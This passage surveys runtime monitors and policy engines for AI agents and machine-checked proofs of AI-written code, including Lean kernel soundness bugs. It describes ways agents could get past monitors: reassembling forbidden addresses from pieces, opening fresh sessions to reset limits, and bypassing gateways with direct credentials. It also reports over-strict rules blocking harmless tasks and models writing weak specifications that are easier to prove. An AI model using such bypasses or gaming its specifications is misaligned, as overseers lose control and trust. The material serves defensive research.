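The exclamation mark means "not". The condition is a Python function with a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop is not on the list, so the robot stops before pouring water on one. If the programmer forgets to list the sink, the rule blocks a harmless action. If the list instead named things that must stay dry, forgetting the laptop would be much worse, because the robot could pour water on it. Instead of stopping the robot, a rule can let the user decide, have the language model reconsider, or trigger a preset action.

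AgentSpec hooks into LangChain, a framework for building agents, before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. The parts that must be trusted include these hooks, LangChain itself and all the condition functions, which nobody has proved correct.

In tests on ten kinds of hazard, the robot agent without AgentSpec carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions for a single kind of hazard. With AgentSpec it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run, but when a rule requires a person's approval, the agent must also wait for that person to respond.

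The result for agents that write code is less clear. Wang and colleagues report intercepting over 90% of risky programs, but in their detailed counts the rules flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run Python, or 79%. The rate reaches 91% only after excluding two categories in which the agent did not write the faulty code it was asked for. The researchers also acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they looked harmless. The rules inspect a program's text before it runs, so a program that assembles a forbidden web address from pieces might get past them.

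AgentSpec also kept a simulated car within the law in all eight test scenarios. One scenario required the car to get past a stationary vehicle and finish its journey, which is a goal rather than a prohibition. AgentSpec could help with this because its rules can change driving settings, but passing the test does not guarantee that the car will always arrive.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the configuration files that had appeared in the examples, and one banned all pouring, even to water plants.

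### VeriGuard's proved policies

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to prove the condition code correct before the agent starts. From a request such as "no emails to addresses outside the company", a language model writes a Python function that accepts or rejects an action, along with constraints that the function must meet. Further steps clear up ambiguities in the request and test the code. Nagini, a verifier for Python, then tries to prove

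{C_pre} *p* {C_post},

meaning that if the preconditions hold when the function *p* starts, the postconditions hold when it finishes. In the email example, a postcondition could be that *p* accepts only if every address on the recipient list belongs to the company.

The function needs that list of recipients, but an agent's output may be ordinary prose, so the system uses a language model a second time, while the agent runs, to extract the list. The proof does not cover this step. If the model omits an outside address from the list, the proved function will approve the email. In the prompt for this step, the explanation in the worked example miswrites "dona@example.com" as "dng@example.com". The system also relies on the correctness of Nagini and of the constraints, which Miculicich and colleagues say a person must check.

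They tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. For comparison, they also had a language model judge directly whether each action broke the policy. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of tasks completed:

| Agent's model | No defence | Language model as judge | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9 / 42.1 | 0 / 40.2 | 0 / 63.3 |
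| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1 / 56.7 | 0 / 51.5 | 0 / 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 / 43.1 | 0 / 44.6 | 0 / 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 / 89.0 | 0 / 68.3 | 0 / 85.1 |

The unproved judge also stopped every attack, so these results are not evidence that the proof helps. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, no attacks were succeeding by the time they added formal verification. The proof might still matter for unusual inputs that appear in neither the tests nor the benchmark. Miculicich and colleagues don't report delays, but calling a language model for every check must take far longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds.

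### Cedar policies and their analysis

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Its policies consist of `permit` and `forbid` rules. Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule applies, and any `forbid` rule that applies overrides every `permit`. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes evaluation fast (*OpenKedge* reports under a millisecond) and lets a program translate whole policies into logical formulas.

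AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each call against Cedar policies. Before a policy takes effect, an analyser checks it for mistakes, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "gold" and "platinum" and so never permits a refund.

The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and someone changes it to exclude them only in orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analyser reports that the new version is more permissive, and a person has to decide whether that was intended.

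Analysis does not show that a policy matches what its author meant in English. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses the analyser's feedback to help a language model write policies. On 200 cases with a reference policy, the model's policy was equivalent to the reference 89% of the time, up from 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

A policy can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated 88 written rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar and replayed recorded runs against the resulting policy. On non-adversarial tasks, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They present the high block rates as better coverage of the written rules. But two of the most frequently triggered rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before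 writing, which an agent in a recording cannot go back and do. They did not measure how many tasks a live agent could have completed.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a Cedar-based proxy that checks an agent's calls and removes protected data from the replies. The data's owner sets the limits, and a policy for a particular agent can only tighten them. Users have to trust the proxy, the platform that identifies the agent, the systems behind the proxy, and a connector that translates each call into the terms the policy uses.

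In tests with simulated business software, the share of runs that leaked protected data or made a forbidden change fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with the proxy. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks completed without the proxy had involved a violation. The share completed safely rose by about 22 percentage points. In four runs, the agent's answer contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had inferred from other data. Keeping a value out of the agent's input is enforceable, but preventing the agent from inferring it is a separate requirement, the fifth in the table above.

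### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Standard Cedar evaluates only the current request, so it cannot express even "send nothing after reading a file" unless another program supplies the history. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents an extension called Dogwood that records what happens in a session. One example permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. However, the caller chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. A caller limited to five sales per session can therefore open a second session and make five more.

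Tiffany and colleagues generate a new policy for each task. For the refund, the policy could require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount is also on it. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads any outside data, so a malicious email cannot influence the policy. Users have to trust the model to interpret their request correctly.

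These policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks, assuming the attacker fully controls the agent. Task success stayed within a few percentage points of an unrestricted agent's. The policies don't protect against an attacker who persuades the agent to give up, because giving up breaks no rule.

### Outside the agent or compiled into it

A monitor can be a separate program or part of the program it checks. Software fault isolation, the method Necula and Lee compared with their packet filters, puts memory checks into the program itself, and Schneider points out that the same approach works for any rule a monitor can enforce. This reduces the overhead of checking, but users have to trust the tool that inserts the checks. The Agda action handlers that test for fuel before each action are also checks inside the program. AgentSpec keeps its rules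 in separate files but puts its hooks in the agent's own software.

Rules outside the agent are easier to change than checks compiled into it, which require rebuilding and reinstalling every agent. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can update external rules without modifying the agent's code. But changing a Dogwood policy ends all open sessions with an error, because the recorded history no longer fits the new rules. An agent halfway through a task then has to start a new session, which has no record of its earlier approvals.

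Neither arrangement covers every action automatically. A gateway works with agents written in any language but checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with its own database password can bypass it. Inserted checks cover every route within one program but not what other programs do on its behalf. Both require someone to list all the relevant actions. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and a rule against sending has to cover them all.

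### When a check fails midway

Blocking an action does not undo the ones before it. In the laptop example, AgentSpec stops the robot after it has filled a mug, picked it up and found the laptop, which leaves it holding a full mug next to the laptop. For a car, stopping can itself be dangerous, and one of the rules o1 wrote made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses to a violation, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

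| Response | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0 | 0 |
| Block the action and continue | 0 | 38.1 |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0 | 44.6 |
| Explain the violation and request a new plan | 11.9 | 62.1 |
| Block the call and request a new plan | 0 | 63.3 |

If a risky action is explained to the agent but not blocked, the agent sometimes goes ahead anyway. Most of VeriGuard's advantage over the language-model judge seems to come from requesting a new plan. When VeriGuard only blocked tool calls, it completed 44.6% of tasks, not far above the judge's 40.2%.

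The monitor can also fail, for example if it loses its connection to the policy engine. Mondl and colleagues' system and Millstone and colleagues' proxy both then block every action. This prevents forbidden actions, but it can leave a task half finished. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old booking and the monitor fails before the agent makes the new one, the customer has no booking.

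## AI-written programs with machine-checked proofs

A proof about a program can cover every input before the program runs, whereas a runtime monitor judges one action at a time. Such proofs used to take too much work for ordinary software, but language models now write many of them. The best-known example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib from C to Lean with little guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. In February 2026, work was still in progress on a faster version with a proof that it matches the readable one. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conversion took about a week, and the main theorem needed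 about 32,000 lines of proof.

Accounts differ on how many agents did the work. Gopinathan credits ten in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), but de Moura mentions only one. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura says ten agents built the small language Radix, so Gopinathan may have confused the two projects.

### What the round trip leaves open

The main theorem is that compressing any sequence of bytes shorter than 1 GiB (1024³ bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. De Moura attributes the size limit to the way Claude built the proof and expects that a human engineer would remove it.

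A program could satisfy this theorem and still be useless:

- Both functions could return their input unchanged, so that nothing gets smaller.
- The compressor could write the bytes in reverse order and the decompressor could reverse them again. No other program could read the files.
- The decompressor could return nonsense for any input that its own compressor never produces, such as a damaged file or one from different software.
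- Either function could take a year to finish.

The theorem covers only one direction, although Gopinathan calls decompression "exactly the inverse" of compression. The same data can be compressed in many valid ways, so a decompressor must also handle files that its own compressor would never write.

lean-zip does better than these imaginary programs, since it passes zlib's tests and has further theorems about its parts. But a person who read only the main theorem could not tell lean-zip from a program that does nothing. A stronger theorem would compare the decompressor with a formal definition of the zlib format, and somebody would then have to read that definition.

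### 105.8 million runs

Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. He also removed the links to the C version of zlib, so that the agent would test only the Lean code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known zlib flaws. It found no memory flaw in lean-zip's own code in 105.8 million runs, but the experiment exposed two bugs.

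A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger both. A ZIP archive records how many bytes each compressed file occupies, and lean-zip's archive reader passes this number to Lean's read function without checking it against the size of the archive. If the recorded size is several exabytes, the program requests more memory than the computer has and crashes. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service (a denial-of-service attack).

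The largest number that fits in the field, 2⁶⁴ − 1, causes a more serious problem in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own records, and the sum wraps around to 23. It therefore reserves 23 bytes but allows the read function to write up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. The file's contents then overflow the buffer and overwrite the memory after it.

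| Part | Relation to the proofs | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Theorems cover it | No memory flaw |
| Archive reader | Lean code without theorems | Denial of service |
| Lean runtime | Every Lean program relies on it | Buffer overflow |

Gopinathan had described the stripped code as "purely the verified code", although the archive reader had no theorems even in the original project. Anyone who hears that a library is verified could make the same assumption. The bugs Csmith found in CompCert were also in the parts that users had to trust.

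Lean's developers fixed the overflow in a release on 14 April 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), the read function now reports an out-of-memory error. The fix does not make the archive reader check the size.

The clean result for the verified code is limited evidence of what the theorems contribute. The tools looked for crashes and memory errors, while the round-trip theorem is about returning the right data and does not mention memory. Lean's types and run-time checks stop ordinary Lean code from reading outside an array, even if no one has proved a theorem about it. This protection is still valuable. The C library has no equivalent, and zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

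The documentation for kim-em's *lean-zip* lists two other gaps. When lean-zip extracts an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Between those steps, a local attacker could replace the folder with a link to another location. Its streaming functions also have no limit on output, so a tiny file could expand until it fills the disk. The round-trip theorem does not rule this out, because a correct compressor can shrink a gigabyte of zeros to almost nothing, and the decompressor then has to restore all of it.

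### In the type or beside the function

As in F*, a Lean programmer can put a guarantee in a function's type or prove it in a separate theorem. Zstandard, a newer compression format, has blocks that store a single byte and the number of times to repeat it. The function `fill` below expands such a block, and its return type guarantees that the output has exactly n bytes:

```
def fill (b : UInt8) (n : Nat) :
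    {out : List UInt8 // out.length = n} :=
  ⟨List.replicate n b, by simp⟩
```

The command `simp` tells Lean to prove the claim by simplifying it. The alternative is an ordinary function with a separate theorem:

```
def fill (b : UInt8) (n : Nat) : List UInt8 :=
  List.replicate n b

theorem fill_length (b : UInt8) (n : Nat) :
    (fill b n).length = n := by simp [fill]
```

Readers can see the guarantee in the function's first lines when the proof is part of its type, but every caller receives the bytes bundled with a proof and has to unpack them. A function whose proof is in a separate theorem reads like ordinary code, but readers have to know that the theorem exists.

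ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Zstandard decompressor in Lean that uses both intrinsic and external verification, sometimes for the same line. Taking the first byte of a repeat block requires a proof that the block isn't empty. The reading function's type guarantees that the block has the requested length, and a separate theorem shows that this length is 1.

A guarantee in the return type comes with every result, so it is easy to reuse. Separate theorems are more flexible, because people can add them later without changing the function, and one theorem can relate two functions, as the round-trip theorem does. The decompressor also builds a table of states for decoding symbols, and a separate theorem covers four facts about it. One is that for every symbol in use and every state in the table, exactly one of the symbol's own states can lead to that state.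 If the return type included all four facts, every caller would have to deal with them. Several language models could prove this theorem in about 20 minutes, but they had to change the table-building code first because its imperative style made proofs difficult.

If a programmer changes `fill` to return n + 1 bytes, the version with the guarantee in its type no longer compiles. The ordinary function still compiles, and the error appears only when somebody rechecks the theorem. But changing a guarantee in a type can affect every function that uses the result. ImperialViolet warns that strong types can make small changes spread this way.

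Neither style makes the specification any stronger. Both accept a version of `fill` that ignores b and returns n zeros.

### Proofs after refactoring

Programmers often refactor code, changing its structure but not its behaviour. Suppose somebody moves the body of the ordinary `fill` into a helper function called `fillBody`. The theorem is still true, but its proof fails. The command `simp [fill]` replaces `fill` with its definition, which is now a call to `fillBody`, and Lean does not expand that call unless the proof names `fillBody`. Writing `simp [fill, fillBody]` fixes the proof. If the guarantee had been in the type, the proof could have moved into the helper with the rest of the body.

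Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. They started with VERINA, a Lean benchmark of 189 programming tasks, and automatically applied five kinds of refactoring. They kept a new version only if Lean could prove that it gave the same result as the original on every input. This left 458 versions of 180 programs. They then rechecked the original proofs without changing them or the specifications.

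The human-written proofs came with the benchmark, and three specialised open models wrote the others. The table gives the percentage of proofs that survived, averaged over tasks, with the range across the three models:

| Change to the program | Human-written proofs | Model-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the result before returning it | 100 | 100 |
| Move the whole body into a helper | 2 | 10–25 |
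| Move one branch into a helper | 18 | 20–25 |
| Swap operands, such as *a* + *b* to *b* + *a* | 18 | 55–61 |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 67 | 88–100 |

On tasks with both model-written and human-written proofs, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often overall. This doesn't show that models write more durable proofs in general, because only 46 tasks came with human-written proofs, most of them for one-line programs, and nobody had written those proofs with future changes in mind. The models also proved only 14–16% of all 189 tasks in five attempts each.

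The human-written proofs usually began by replacing the function's name with its definition, as in the `fill` example. Some of the models' proofs began by stating that the function equals its original body. Lean can confirm this even after the body moves into a helper, and such proofs survived in all six tasks where they occurred. They failed in all three tasks where the refactoring changed the body itself, because the statement no longer matched.

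A broken proof may need very little repair. In 139 proofs that failed because of a new helper, Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to one command. This repaired 109 proofs in total, 51 of the 54 written by humans but only 58 of the 85 written by models.

### How much models can verify

*P³* (2026) groups benchmarks for verified code by whether the model must write only the proof, the code and proof for a supplied specification, or the specification, code and proof.

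The tools also differ in what the model writes. In Lean and Rocq, it writes proof steps that a kernel checks. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, an automatic solver attempts the proof, and the model adds hints such as loop invariants. Verus does much the same for Rust.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, published in November, had Claude Opus 4.7 write all three parts in Dafny and then translated the programs into Rust. They used 687 LeetCode problems from the benchmark VeriContest and made ten attempts at each:

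| Requirement | Attempts that met it and those above |
|---|---|
| None | 6,870 |
| Dafny verified every component | 1,545 |
| The program passed hidden tests | 1,316 |
| The specification passed its own checks | 535 |

The final success rate is 7.8%. The best published rate on these problems had been 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but the two systems were allowed different numbers of attempts and repairs. Of the fully verified programs, 229 failed the hidden tests. A wrong specification seems the most likely cause, although a mistake in the translation or in the tests could also explain the failures.

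The full VeriContest benchmark, published in May 2026 with results for ten models, has 946 problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of them. When given the code and specification and asked for a Verus proof, it succeeded on 13.95%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) repeats these figures, and its title suggests that proof writing may not have remained the bottleneck for long.

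Benchmarks have also moved from small exercises towards real software. *AutoSpec* (November 2026) uses a mechanical translator to turn existing Rust programs into Lean, because a language model could change what a program does while translating it. *Vero* (August 2026) contains 43 Lean tasks, each spanning several files.

Also in August, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reported 22 Rocq theorems about functions in another compression library, this one written in C. Agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the specifications. The work also showed that one part of the decoder has undefined behaviour, for which C's rules guarantee no result, when it receives no input.

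*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reports that AutoRocq, an agent that can search Rocq's libraries as it works, proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas from program verification. It proved 48.0% of purely mathematical lemmas. Lemmas about programs tend to come with many assumptions about number ranges and earlier branches, only some of which matter.

Models were much weaker a few years earlier. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) reports that earlier researchers collected 520 errors when they tried GPT-3.5 on 579 theorems about distributed systems in Rocq. Bayazıt and colleagues got better results with newer models, mainly on short proofs, but some attempts repeated the same step over and over.

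### Specifications that require too little

Few people will read 32,000 lines of proof. If the proof checker is sound, they need to read the specification but not the proof.

Vempaty and colleagues show that a high verification rate can be misleading. They repeated a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 small tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked those programs for properties such as terminating and not reading outside an array, but not for computing the right answer. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts still passed ordinary tests. On LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark, Dafny accepted 92.2% of the attempts, but only 55.2% passed the tests.

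A postcondition can also be there and require almost nothing. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give an example from an existing benchmark. The input is a list of the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. The method should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top, but its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Dafny therefore also accepts this program:

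```
method AddedRungs(rungs: array<int>, dist: int)
  returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the benchmark's program returns 462 and this one returns 0. The benchmark had labelled the specification strong.

People write weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, a distributed system its developers verified in Dafny. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. Other researchers disabled the filter for repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

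A model may also write a weak specification because it is easier to prove. In tests with the verification tool Why3, *TrustedCode* (2026) found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when it could not translate or prove a complex one.

### Finding a weak specification

Vempaty and colleagues require at least one postcondition to mention a definition from a separate specification file, which takes less than 10 milliseconds to check. This check catches missing postconditions, but it also rejects good ones that don't use such a definition, such as "the result is twice the input". It would accept a definition that is always true.

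A better test of a specification is whether it rejects wrong answers. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is too weak if it accepts 0. VeriContest turns each postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and incorrect outputs. Tests of this kind were among the checks that reduced Vempaty and colleagues' successes from 1,316 to 535. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a similar approach in Dafny, in which the model has to try again if the verifier accepts a test that should fail. But these methods find only the mistakes that their tests cover.

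DafnyCert looks for evidence that covers every input. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, and Dafny must prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code, so if the proof succeeds, the specification must determine the output.

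To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert makes small changes to the code and keeps the versions that still verify. It then looks for an input that makes one of these versions give a different result from the original. The altered program and the input form a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny, as in the ladder example.

Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 methods, 91.3% of them automatically, and found that 3,323 of the methods had weak specifications. For one benchmark, a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. In that benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. This probably overstates the share among all specifications written this way, because Silva and colleagues had to leave out methods that Dafny could not verify, and weak specifications are easier to verify.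 In the smaller benchmark, which people had labelled, 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak.

A strong specification can still be wrong, such as a postcondition that allows only one output by requiring the ladder method to always return 0. When a task has several acceptable answers, a weak specification can be exactly right. Any accurate specification of a compressor is weak because it must allow the many valid ways to compress the same data.

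### Can a model write the specification?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the ability to write specifications separately from the ability to write proofs about whole programs in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* Six models received the description and a working solution for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and had to write a specification in Rocq. One task is to sort the elements at every third position of a list and leave the others unchanged. A good specification requires the output to contain the same elements as the input. Without that condition, a program could put zeros in every third position and still satisfy the specification.

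The researchers tested each specification on input-output pairs, about 756 correct and ten incorrect per task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to prove that the specification accepted every correct pair. For each incorrect pair, the model first judged whether the specification accepted it, and attempted a proof only if the answer was yes. If such a proof succeeded, it showed that the specification was too weak.

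| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 2 |

Gemini's 46 specifications are 28.05% of the total. The low scores may have as much to do with Gemini's ability to write proofs as with the quality of the specifications. Experts had also written and reviewed a specification for every task, and Gemini could prove for only 50 of them that they accepted all the correct pairs.

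Every specification that accepted the correct pairs also rejected the incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise. But the evidence is weak, because each task had only ten incorrect pairs and Gemini judged whether a specification rejected them. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### Reducing what a person has to read

Automatic checks can help find bad specifications, but somebody still has to compare each specification with what the users want. Vero's developers can prove that some specifications are impossible to satisfy, but they had people review every specification because formal audits cannot show that a specification is complete.

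De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. A model then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. The reader has to judge only the simple program, which many programmers find easier than reading logical formulas.

*lf-lean*, a translation of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean, needed even less reading. A translation should preserve meaning, so the developers defined correctness once for the whole kind of task and checked every statement against that definition automatically. They report about two person-days of work and estimate that translating by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. The same approach could work for refactoring, where the old program serves as the specification for the new one. For a program that does something new, people have to decide what it should do before writing the specification.

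## The false Collatz disproof and trust in the Lean proof checker

The guarantees of lean-zip, LeanPlan, Axon and Keel all depend on Lean's proof checker being sound. In July 2026 that checker accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The separately written checker nanoda, which people run to catch such mistakes, also accepted it.

### Proof objects and protected theorems

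Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such a proof usually has too many steps to check by hand, so people use a proof assistant. Most of a proof assistant's code helps users find proofs, and that code has bugs. Designers have two ways to keep those bugs from producing false theorems.

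One goes back to Automath, a system that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. The proof assistant writes out each proof in full, as an object that a small, separate program called the kernel can check. Logicians call this requirement the de Bruijn criterion, and Lean and Rocq both meet it. In both, the proof object is a program whose type is the proposition, and the kernel checks that the program has that type. For example, a function that swaps the members of a pair proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". A user can also export the object to a file and check it with a kernel written by someone else.

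The other way comes from LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), Robin Milner's proof assistant of the 1970s. According to Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Milner designed the programming language ML to support proof assistants. ML lets a programmer protect a type so that only one module can create its values. In LCF the protected type is the type of theorems, and the module has a function for each rule of inference. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other code may call these functions in any order, but ML will not compile code that creates a theorem without them. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants use this design.

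LCF is close to intrinsic verification in the 2019 sense, because having the type "theorem" guarantees that a statement has a proof. LCF does not need to store the proof steps, but users have to trust ML's compiler and runtime for every proof, and a second checker has no finished proof object to examine. Lean's design allows an external check but requires storing proofs that can be enormous.

The external check matters most when the proof comes from somebody untrustworthy. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean compiles the file, and a malicious metaprogram can tamper with a kernel running in the same process. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator. The recipient writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms, then runs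 a kernel to check an exported copy of the proof.

### The search for bugs in March

In March 2026, Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for such proofs. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. The experts' hints were better for some systems than for others, so the counts are a poor way to rank the systems.

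Still, the result fitted Lean's reputation. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) noted that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, in its entire release history. People had periodically reported such bugs in Rocq.

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, then argued that independent kernels would not fail together. A similar argument in Lean's June 2026 slides is that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. That is true, but comparing kernels cannot detect an error that they all make.

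### One proof, two unrelated bugs

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. It left no steps out, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had also organised the fuzzing of lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day.

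de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains which check was missing. A Lean datatype can refer to itself inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle "list of trees", the kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks that instead. But some types have a parameter that their contents never use, such as a list tagged with a unit of measurement. The tag disappears from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked whether it was meaningful. Kumar's proof put a meaningless expression in such a place and derived a falsehood from it.

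nanoda did check that place. However, it had an unrelated gap in its check of expressions that read a field from a record, and the meaningless expression fitted that gap. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

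lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had ported that part of the official code. So one of the two alternative kernels had a different mistake and the other had the same one.

An ordinary Lean user could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's front end checks these parameters. The false disproof worked only because it sent the datatype straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms to prevent this. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can bypass the front end by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad declarations.

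### More bugs in the official kernel

Besides the Collatz bug, Lean had another bug that summer. The release note for Lean version 4.32.1 (2026), dated 22 July, describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect Comparator users. Exploiting it requires running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where the program would have more direct ways to get a false proof accepted anyway.

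According to Lean's note for version 4.32.2 (2026), the Collatz bug can be exploited even when comparator checks the proof, and anyone who checks untrusted proofs should update nanoda as well.

Lean's note for version 4.33.0 (2026), from 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including those two, and a possible sixth. Two of the five bugs affected comparator users who did not also run an external checker such as nanoda. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had found the newer bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's note for version 4.33.1 (2026) reports that the release tightens the rules for datatypes again. Claude's failure to find a bug in the official kernel in March was therefore weak evidence that the kernel had none.

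The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean checkers on a shared set of tests, now includes a test for the Collatz bug. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the bad proof. An old official kernel (version 4.28.0) and a program that only parses the file accept it, one entry declined the test, and one crashed. These results don't show how many entries would have rejected the proof in July, because their developers could read about the bug first. Names such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda" suggest that some entries share code or ideas with nanoda.

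nanoda itself did well later in the year. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* shows no wrong verdicts on the tests that have an expected answer, though nanoda declined two valid files. It checked Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in 16 minutes.

### Paulson's criticism and the reply

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, published his criticism two days after the Collatz fix. He acknowledged that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too. But he knew of no case of an independent checker detecting an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and this time nanoda had also accepted the false disproof. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either.

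The bugs that Selsam found answer part of this, since nanoda caught mistakes that the official kernel had missed. But they came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from a proof published in good faith.

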